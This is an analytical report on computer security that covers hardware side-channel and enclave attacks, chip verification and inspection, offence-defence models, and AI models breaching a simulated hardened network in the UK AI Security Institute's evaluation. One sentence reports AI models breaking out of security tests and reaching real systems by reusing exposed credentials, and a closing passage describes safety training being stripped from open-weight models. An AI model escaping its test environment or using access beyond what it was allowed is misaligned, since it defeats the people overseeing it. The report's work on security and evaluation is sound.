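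Small, slow chips can leak secrets as well. A secure element is a chip that stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab showed that secure elements from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, leaked their signing keys because the time one calculation took depended on a secret. An attacker who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes could clone a YubiKey 5, a widely used device for logging in to websites. The flaw, which Roche named EUCLEAK, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level.

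The faulty code was in Infineon's own cryptographic library, which the public could not read. Roche worked out how it behaved by studying a similar Infineon chip in a card he could program. Evaluators at that level normally see the confidential implementation, so EUCLEAK is evidence that a few privileged readers can miss the same flaw for years. If the code had been public, an outside expert would probably have looked for the flaw early, because cryptographers had been warning about secret-dependent timing since the 1990s. Even so, publication might not have exposed it sooner, since Heartbleed lasted two years in public code.

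YubiKey's manufacturer switched to a different library in May 2024, but owners cannot update the software on keys they already have. NinjaLab still advised people to keep using these keys, because the attack requires physical access, skill and expensive equipment, whereas password theft through fake websites is common.

### Checking what a distant computer is running

Reproducible builds let people check a program they download, but not one running on someone else's server. Secure enclaves are meant to solve this. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory so that even the server's owner should be unable to read it. It also signs a statement identifying the code in the enclave, a process called attestation. The decentralised monitors that Peterson and colleagues imagined would need something similar.

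In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated enclaves on recent Intel and AMD servers with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the repetitions revealed enough to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted. With that key, an attacker can pass off any program as a protected one. The researchers also passed the checks for Nvidia's protected AI chips while running work outside any enclave.

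*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different attack, which uses a device whose parts cost $159. The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypts properly.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as outside what its enclaves are designed to resist. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The disagreement matters most to customers who distrust the company that owns the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, explains that the customer has to trust the cloud company to keep the hardware safe while distrusting the software it runs. Such an enclave is useful against a hacker who has taken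 over the cloud's software, but does not help much if a technician is corrupt or a government orders the company to open the machine.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), only a change to the processor's encryption circuit can fix repeating ciphertext, and machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack in the meantime. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects have therefore begun to check that an enclave is in an approved location. This is sensible, but it makes the projects rely on large cloud companies again, when they had adopted enclaves so that anyone could take part without them. Guards also cannot stop an attack that uses only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's enclaves, in which malicious software on the host prevents the chip from setting up its memory protections properly.

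### Is the design right?

Engineers write a chip's design in a language that resembles a programming language, and software turns the design into a circuit. They can therefore verify the design in much the same way as a program. The specification is the instruction set, which defines what each instruction must do. Many industrial proofs are bounded, meaning they cover only a limited number of clock cycles. An unbounded proof uses induction, as the buffer proof did, and covers a run of any length.

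Kunz and colleagues explain that companies rarely verify an entire chip because someone has to specify the security-relevant behaviour of every component, including those that connect to other devices. Many companies consider this too much work. Engineers usually verify components separately, so they can miss flaws in how the components interact. Leaks through power consumption are even harder to check for, because they depend on continuously varying voltages and the proof tools work with ones and zeros.

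Outsiders can attempt such a proof only if they can read the design. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use without paying for a licence, unlike x86 and Arm. However, a company can keep the design of its RISC-V processor secret, so buyers need the design to be open too. One open design is Ibex, a small processor maintained by lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company. Ibex is the main processor in OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, the chip on which a device's other security features depend. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that, after seven years of development, OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were in Chromebooks on sale to the public.

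OpenTitan's openness attracted the extra reviewers that Raymond hoped for, probably because Google and its partners made outside research part of the project. OpenTitan mixes its secrets with random numbers to hide them from anyone measuring the chip's power consumption. lowRISC says that university researchers who tested this protection found a potential weakness in the random-number generator, which the project replaced before production. A method developed with other academics exposed a weakness in the way two copies of the Ibex processor check each other, which lowRISC also fixed before manufacture. Tests on finished chips led to further changes, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

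#### Pointers with enforced limits

Hardware can also make flawed software safer. In an ordinary computer, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, and a faulty program can change it to any other number. CHERI, a design from Cambridge and its partners, replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains the location, the limits of the region the program may use and a list of permitted operations, such as reading or writing. A hidden tag marks it as genuine. Programs can make a new capability only from an existing one, and the new one can't have wider limits or more permissions. The chip enforces these rules, providing the capability-based security that Peterson and colleagues wanted.

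On a CHERI processor, the pointer in the earlier buffer example would carry the buffer's 16-byte limit, and the processor would block the first write beyond it. The program would probably still crash, but the attacker could not use the overflow to take control.

Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors caused 70 per cent of its security vulnerabilities. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, reliably stops more than two-thirds of such errors, according to IoT Insider. If both figures hold for other software, CHERIoT would stop nearly half of all vulnerabilities without anyone finding them first.

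These benefits depend on the processor enforcing the limits correctly. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) checked this for Microsoft's open-source version of Ibex with CHERIoT added, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*. They proved that, starting from the same state, the processor makes exactly the sequence of memory reads and writes that the specification requires, for as long as it runs. They also proved that it never gets permanently stuck, provided memory responds within a fixed time.

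The work uncovered about 30 bugs, four of which let a program extend its own access. In one of them, the processor subtracted the size of a memory access from the upper limit of the region. If the limit was 0 and the size was 4, the result wrapped round to 2^32 − 4, and the processor allowed accesses far outside the region. In another bug, the designers had left out a check because they thought an earlier stage made it unnecessary, but an interruption at the wrong moment could bypass that stage. Ploix and colleagues note that the design was still immature and that ordinary testing would have found some of the bugs, but they doubt it would have found those that need several instructions to interact.

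The proof does not cover multiplication and division, the debugging mode, certain memory faults or timing. A separate project, VeriCHERI, checked the same processor for leaks and found that a timing attack could in principle reveal a little about any word in memory. This was possible even though the processor is simple and has no branch predictor, the component that Spectre attacks exploit.

Verifying a fast processor would be much harder. CHERIoT-Ibex handles each instruction in three stages and has no built-in cache, while a laptop processor has several caches and works on hundreds of instructions at once. Ploix and colleagues note that when Arm verified its larger processors, it obtained only bounded proofs and left out the memory management unit. AI may reduce the labour, as it has for software. But a fast chip also needs a specification that covers information leaks, and instruction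 sets still lack one.

#### A public attack trial

From July to October 2020, DARPA's Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) trial offered rewards for breaking secure processors designed to stop attackers from using software to exploit hardware weaknesses. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours trying. They found ten vulnerabilities in more than 980 processors, and MeriTalk reports that seven were critical and three were high in severity. The teams fixed three of the flaws during the trial and confirmed that the repairs worked.

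That is one success for every 1,300 hours of effort. We would need the same figure for ordinary processors attacked by the same people to know how much the secure designs contributed. PortSwigger reports that most of the critical flaws came from interactions between different parts of the systems, where Kunz and colleagues expect component-by-component verification to fail. The trial also used virtual processors, according to FedScoop's *DARPA makes hardware bug bounty platform open source*. This let DARPA find mistakes before anyone paid for manufacturing, but the trial could not show whether a factory would build the designs faithfully.

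### Does the chip match the design?

A factory, a supplier or a courier could replace a good chip with an altered one, and the label would look the same. After a batch of his own products failed, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang dissolved the casings of memory cards sold under one brand and capacity. He found a wide variety of chips inside, some of which he suspected came from unauthorised production. A proof about a chip's design cannot reveal such substitutions. Kunz and colleagues exclude tampering that happens after engineers have approved the final design.

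Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, compares several ways of looking inside a chip. His own method works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. The user removes the infrared-blocking filter from a digital camera, shines an infrared lamp through the back of the chip and photographs the circuits while the chip is still in its device.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Chip survives? |
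|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Individual transistors | Any chip that nobody opens | No |
| Infrared (IRIS) | Memory blocks and other structures larger than about a micron | Individual gates in modern chips; chips in opaque packages | Yes |
| Ordinary X-ray | The size of the silicon and the position of its wires | The pattern of the circuits | Yes |
| High-energy X-ray scan | The pattern of transistors | Tampering on the way back from the laboratory | Yes |
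| Chip-specific identifier | That a chip is the same one somebody recorded earlier | Tampering before the recording | Yes |

High-energy scanning looks like the ideal method, but the X-ray source Huang describes, in Switzerland, is the size of a building. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes research on such scans as still at an early stage. A cheaper method is to identify each chip by tiny random variations in its manufacturing, which give it a fingerprint that is very hard to copy. A buyer can then confirm that the chip that arrived is the one that left the factory. This check would miss a chip that the factory had altered, because that chip would have a valid fingerprint too.

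Some alterations are very hard to detect. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described a way to tamper with a chip by changing only the impurities that make a transistor conduct, leaving the layout untouched. Huang considers this undetectable by electron microscopes, X-rays and IRIS. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes with a special imaging technique, but the process destroys the chip.

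Huang therefore suggests combining IRIS with tests that the chip runs on itself. A tampered chip could include extra circuitry that fakes the right test results. If the test depends on enough of the chip's internal state, that circuitry has to be large, and the camera should pick it up. Huang roughly estimates that for a chip with 28-nanometre features, a few extra bits of state would force an attacker to alter several square microns. This assumes that the attacker cannot scatter the additions across the chip.

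#### How many chips to open

A buyer who can afford to destroy some chips can open a random sample and use the rest. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the buyer opens 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, assuming the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 78 per cent.

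Sampling works badly against an attacker who alters a single chip for a chosen victim. If one chip in a batch of a million is altered, opening 300 gives the buyer only about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the buyer would have to destroy 950,000 chips.

Buyers can make targeting harder by choosing their chips at random from a large stock, because an attacker who does not know which chip the victim will get has to alter many. If the buyers open 300 chips to inspect them, an attacker who wants at least an even chance of escaping detection can alter no more than about 0.23 per cent of the stock. The victim's chance of getting an altered chip is then at most about 1 in 430. Random choice does not protect against somebody swapping the chip afterwards, but fingerprints and infrared inspection are useful against this.

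Most people would also have to rely on someone else to inspect the chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* treats obtaining a reliable blueprint and establishing why a user should trust the inspector as separate steps in checking a chip. Open designs help with the blueprint. Huang observes that without one, an inspector does not know what the chip should look like.

### Closed tools, few factories and slow chips

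Like Thompson's altered compiler, the software that turns a design into a circuit could add a hidden back door. Unaltered tools can also weaken a chip's security. lowRISC explains that they remove redundancy to save space and power, but OpenTitan relies on redundancy to protect against attacks that measure power use. The simplified circuit still gives the right answers, so it would pass a check that it is logically equivalent to the design, even though the protection was gone. lowRISC marks the parts that the tools must leave alone, then uses an open-source prover to check the resulting circuit.

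Many of the best tools for checking hardware are commercial and closed. Ploix and colleagues published their proof code, but they ran it in Jasper, a tool sold by the design-software company Cadence, so anyone who wants to repeat the proof in the same way needs a licence. The researchers hope the code will also run in non-commercial tools, which would let far more people check the proof.

Only a few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced processors. They keep their manufacturing details confidential, so even a team with an open design usually cannot publish the final layout. SkyWater, an American manufacturer, has released these details for a 130-nanometre process, which was advanced around 2001. Gates made with this process are nearly 3 microns tall, or two to three pixels in Huang's sharpest infrared image, while a gate made with a 28-nanometre process is smaller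 than one pixel. Older factories can therefore make chips that are easier to inspect, but larger and slower.

The techniques that make processors fast also make them leak data and make them hard to verify. A fully open computer is not yet possible either. Huang, who built an open-source laptop, wrote in bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that no modern computer can start up without several pieces of closed software.

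Buterin replies that a system can combine slow, trusted parts with fast, untrusted ones. This fits his short-term target of securing tasks such as signing documents. The combination works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A fast computer might spend months finding the factors of a large number, which a slow chip can then confirm with one multiplication. In a power station, a fast controller could propose settings while a slow, trusted chip rejects any outside a safe range. The fast part could still stop working, so the station would need a safe way to run without it.

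The trusted part also has to show users clearly what they are approving. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose staff approved payments with separate signing devices. The hackers took the money without stealing the devices' keys, by altering the web page on which staff reviewed a transfer. The devices did not display the transaction in a form that would have exposed the change. A slow, trusted signing device would need its own screen and enough software to show what each transaction does, all of which would also have to be verified and inspected.

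Combining parts does much less to protect privacy. If a fast, untrusted processor has to read someone's medical records or messages, a trusted chip can check the answer afterwards but cannot undo a leak. Cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data would keep the records hidden, but for large tasks such as running an AI model they are still far slower than ordinary computing. Buterin's reply is therefore convincing for wallets, signatures and safety limits, but weak for hospital records or private conversations with an AI model in the cloud.

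## Would better-secured software favour defenders over attackers?

Even if engineers build secure cores of the kind Buterin wants, ordinary software will surround them for years, and both attackers and defenders will use AI to search it for flaws. Who gains from that search depends on the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance changes with the amount both sides spend, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

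Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall is little use because invaders can go round it, so the second half is worth far more to the defender than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

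### When both sides search harder

In software, the gap in the wall is a zero day, a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect this many zero days:

A × (N − D)/N

If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker will have 0.9 zero days on average, because the two have probably found different flaws. The average rises to 2.5 if they each find five, then falls back to 0.9 if they each find nine and to zero if they each find all ten. Extra effort on both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

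The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and found the same basic pattern. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than human experts do. The evidence on this is mixed, since Calif and OpenAI found the same fault in PHP, but Cal.com's AI scanners found different ones.

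The assumption about new flaws matters more in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

### The chance of at least one way in

An attacker often needs only one flaw, so a defender may care less about the expected number of zero days than about the chance that there is at least one. Suppose an attacker finds each of *N* flaws with probability *a*, and the defender fixes each one in time with probability *d*. A given flaw then lets the attacker in with probability a(1 − d). The attacker fails only if every flaw fails them, so:

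chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

| Flaws (*N*) | Attacker finds each (*a*) | Defender fixes each in time (*d*) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 63% |
| 30 | 100% | 99% | 26% |

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker can find one in ten, fixing half the flaws achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can still find about five on average. Fixing 99 per cent works well against this attacker, but badly against one who can find every flaw, because one flaw still remains on average and one is enough for an attack.

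The probability *d* covers the whole repair process, including installation. If defenders find 99 per cent of the flaws, write patches for 90 per cent of those and install 80 per cent of the patches in time, *d* is only about 71 per cent. Even the weaker attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of getting in.

Patching raises *d*, and proof lowers *N*. The last row of the table shows the result if proof removes 70 of the 100 flaws before release. To match that result by patching alone, the defender would have to fix 99.7 per cent of the flaws in time. Proof also stays useful as attackers improve, as Peterson and colleagues argued.

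The 70 flaws represent memory errors, based on the percentage Microsoft reported. astrangeattractor uses the same percentage for security vulnerabilities in general, but it is much more accurate for large programs written in C or C++ than for software as a whole. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by the attack-tracking company VulnCheck, links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to plugins for WordPress, the website software. Programmers write these plugins mainly in PHP, which manages memory automatically. To prove such a plugin secure, somebody would have to specify, for instance, who is allowed to change a page, and then prove that the plugin checks this.

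The formula assumes that flaws are fixed independently of one another, which is rarely true. Suppose half of all organisations fix everything in time and the other half fix nothing. On average *d* is 50 per cent, as in the first row of the table, but only about half of the organisations suffer a breach, instead of nearly all. The formula also assumes that any single unfixed flaw is enough for a breach. In a well-designed network the attacker has to get through several layers, and if two independent layers each fail 63 per cent of the time, both fail only 40 per cent of the time.

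### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tested AI models against Zero Energy, a network with several such layers that simulates the computers of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for the models to find. The designers planted no weaknesses in Zero Energy.

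Each model started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network, but it had no network account. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator in the research section, which had a separate account system from the corporate and management sections. The defences included signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitored individual machines for attacks.

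*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

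AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in setting up the router let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. The result is therefore much better evidence about the inner layers than about the outer one.

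GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. But the runs all attacked the same network, so they don't show how many other networks contain a usable route. Real networks may be easier to attack because they have careless users and forgotten machines, but also harder because many have staff who respond to intrusions.

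Despite these reservations, progress has been fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's chief executive had expected the new network to resist attack for much longer. In the breach formula, *a* is rising quickly, at least for attackers who have the strongest models without their safeguards.

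The company in the simulation could have run the same test on itself. Each run costs $168, so a defender could look for attack routes after every change to its network. No organisation could afford to have human experts do this that often. Whether this helps depends on how quickly the defender can close the routes the model finds.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The NCSC announced in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but did not give a number. The attackers combined automated hacking frameworks, designed for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission.

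The frameworks made these attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the weaknesses were not new and attackers could already get the same tools elsewhere. Attackers could now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

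These attacks look very different from Zero Energy, where the models did original research. The simplest explanation is that most attackers don't need original research while easier targets remain. An organisation that already follows good practice is in less immediate danger than the Zero Energy result alone would suggest. But that danger could rise quickly if easy targets became scarce or if models like GPT-6.2 Astra became cheap and widely available.

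### Many more known flaws, somewhat more exploited ones

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a different tracker, whose count for 2026 was slightly lower, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Microsoft issued 1,415 advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June.

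Very few of these flaws lead to known attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of first-time exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft's October release fixed only one flaw that attackers had already exploited.

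The falling percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because the harm to defenders depends on the number of exploited flaws, not their share of the total. Applying VulnCheck's percentages to the annual counts gives about 900 exploited flaws for 2025 and about 1,400 for 2026 up to mid-November, an increase of more than half. Other measurements vary widely. Cisco's research unit, Talos, found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent while published flaws rose by 105 per cent. Google found that exploitation grew by almost 100 per cent, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

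All three sets of figures indicate that exploitation has grown. Analysts draw on different lists and periods, which may explain much of the spread. The figures do not measure the damage, because one flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of organisations. They also leave out flaws that attackers are exploiting undetected.

### From discovery to repair

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its models, including those found through Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to its strongest hacking models. In November 2026 VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4 per cent of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix.

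The true fix rate is probably higher, since the ledger may not yet include every repair and some reports will be duplicates or mistakes. But even if half of the 4,866 reports were invalid, only 8 per cent of the rest would have a recorded fix, far below the 99 per cent that the breach formula requires.

Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. But Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, whereas the maintainer of a small library may be one volunteer with a day job. AI may therefore widen the gap between well-maintained and neglected software, even if it makes software safer on average.

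A published patch still has to reach the machines that need it. Tenable, a security firm that contributed data to Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that organisations faced significantly more flaws on the US government's list of those they must patch. Meanwhile, Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

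VulnCheck's data on timing show how much faster patching could achieve. Of the 495 flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026:

- About 23 per cent came under attack on or before the day of publication, or had no published entry at all. A customer who installs patches promptly has little protection against these.
- 15 per cent came under attack within the following month.
- About 61 per cent came under attack later than that, and nearly half of these had been public for more than a year.

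Most of the newly exploited flaws were therefore old enough for a careful organisation to have fixed them. VulnCheck found that roughly 200 were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the equivalent periods of 2024 and 2025. Some attacks probably began before anyone recorded them, which would make the real delays shorter. Still, these data are hard to reconcile with Galois's claim that defenders lose any contest based on patching. For now, many organisations lose because they install patches too late or not at all.

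Galois's argument is stronger for the 23 per cent, because proof could have ruled out some of those flaws before release. That share will grow if attackers' AI becomes able to find new flaws with less effort than it needs to exploit old ones.

### Ways in that need no software flaw

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a rough idea of how many breaches better software could prevent. Attackers first got in with stolen or guessed credentials in 22 per cent of the breaches it examined, by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20 per cent and by phishing (deceiving people with fake messages) in 16 per cent. Software with no vulnerabilities would have blocked the first step in only about a fifth of these breaches, though it might have stopped some of the others later.

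For example, testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an exercise in which they attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time, and took over the central Windows account system in both. At the government body, they got into a web application through accounts that still had their default passwords. They used the application to send convincing internal emails, which gave them access to four workstations. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) explains that the body's certificate service would then issue credentials in somebody else's name, because an administrator had misconfigured it.

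A mathematical proof that the certificate service followed its instructions would have made no difference, because the instructions themselves were unsafe. Proof could help if the specification ruled out dangerous settings, but the supplier would then have to decide what every customer may do. Staff at one of the two organisations isolated infected machines within 20 minutes, while nobody responded at the other, and software design has little influence on that difference.

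AI systems use these routes too. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke out of security tests and reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Insiders are even harder to defend against, because they have permission to do some of the things an attacker wants to do. Verified isolation can limit the damage by giving each employee and program access only to what they need, but somebody must have full control of the most sensitive systems. A proof about new software also doesn't protect old equipment, such as a controller that a factory installed in 2005 and cannot update. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

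Suppose software flaws give an attacker a 63 per cent chance of getting in, and all other routes, such as passwords, deception and bad settings, together give an independent chance of 40 per cent. The overall chance is then 1 − (0.37 × 0.60), or 78 per cent. Removing every software flaw would reduce it to 40 per cent, and organisations would have to deal with the other routes to reduce it further. Attackers would presumably put more effort into those routes, so the real benefit would be smaller. It would still be large for systems with few users and few settings, such as a signing device or the safety controls of a power station.

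### Will the danger pass?

Talos expects the surge in vulnerabilities to level off once AI has worked through old code. Buterin also expects the difficult period to be temporary, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports both forecasts if defenders can find most of the flaws. The weakness in these forecasts is that programmers keep writing new code.

Suppose a program gains *r* new flaws each month and its defenders find and fix a fraction *f* of all the flaws in it. The number of flaws settles at *r/f*, where monthly fixes equal new flaws. With 20 new flaws a month and a 10 per cent repair rate, that is about 200 flaws. Raising the repair rate to 50 per cent cuts this to 40, but if AI also lets programmers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the number rises to 80. Proof helps by reducing *r*, provided developers apply it to new code before release.

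Whether code appears secure also depends on which model searches it. A company that had tested the Zero Energy network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no route to the administrator's password, but the network would still have been insecure. Each stronger model may find flaws in code that defenders thought they had finished securing. Researchers could test this by having every new model search the same version of a heavily examined program, such as Firefox, with all previously found flaws fixed. If successive models find fewer serious flaws, Talos is probably right about old code.

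*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes several reasons that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gives for expecting a longer struggle. An automated attack produces a clear signal when it works, because the exploit runs or the malware connects back to the attacker. Defensive work often produces no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down however good their AI is.

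Researchers had reached similar conclusions before the latest models appeared. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that new AI capabilities could shift the balance towards attackers. Academic researchers led by Wenbo Guo (2025) also expected attackers to benefit more in the short term. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more cautious in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He distinguished many ways AI could affect the balance, some favouring attackers and others defenders, so a single verdict would be misleading.

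Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technologies shift the balance much. Part of his evidence is that death rates in conflict show no clear trend over several centuries, despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, if attack became easier, states might avoid war or spend more on defence out of fear, and the death rate might not change. A balance that was stable over centuries could also include several very bad years, which is what the NCSC is worried about.

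The optimists and pessimists disagree less about whether better-secured software will eventually favour defenders than about how long that will take and who will be hurt in the meantime. On present evidence, the pessimists have the better case for the next few years. Attackers already have more easy targets than they need, and the ledger suggests that fixing vulnerabilities lags far behind finding them. The optimists have a good case where software has active maintainers and customers who install updates.

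Formal verification avoids part of Chismon's difficulty. Before anyone changes a live system, a proof checker gives defenders the clear signal they otherwise lack, so AI agents can work on proofs as freely as attackers' agents work on exploits. But engineers at a water company, for example, still have to decide when they can safely turn off the pumps to replace their software.

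## Does open release help those who want to do harm?

The dual-use objection to open release, that it equips attackers as well as defenders, takes three forms. Attackers can use published tools to find flaws. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. And if some software becomes almost impossible to break into, criminals will use it too.

### Tools that find and fix flaws

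DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, had teams build systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real projects. The finalists' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA reports that all seven finalist teams have since published their systems as open source. One of these, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security.

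The systems find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and then write a patch. An attacker has no use for the patch, but the flaw and the input are a good start on an exploit. How much each side benefits therefore depends on who runs the systems first. If the maintainers do, and get the same results as in the final, they fix 43 flaws and know about another 11. An attacker who then runs the same systems finds only those 11, while one who runs them before the maintainers has 54 flaws to choose from. In practice the results vary from run to run, so even a late attacker would probably find a few flaws that the maintainers had missed.

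The systems in the final also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. The sample is tiny, and AI has since become much better at writing patches. But most operating systems are written in C, and many memory errors occur in C code. If published tools find flaws in C more easily than they repair them, attackers gain more from those tools than the overall totals suggest.

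In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Some people warned that it would set off a wave of break-ins, but that didn't happen, and defenders came to use such scanners routinely. Attackers do misuse defensive tools, as the hacking frameworks of autumn 2026 showed. But withholding the tools would mostly hurt volunteers who maintain small software libraries, because they usually can't build their own and well-funded attackers can.

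The contest systems also relied on large language models, many of them commercial, and the teams published mainly the software around those models. An attacker still needs a capable model that will carry out their requests, so releasing the models themselves is a more serious matter.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It loses all these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reversed the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

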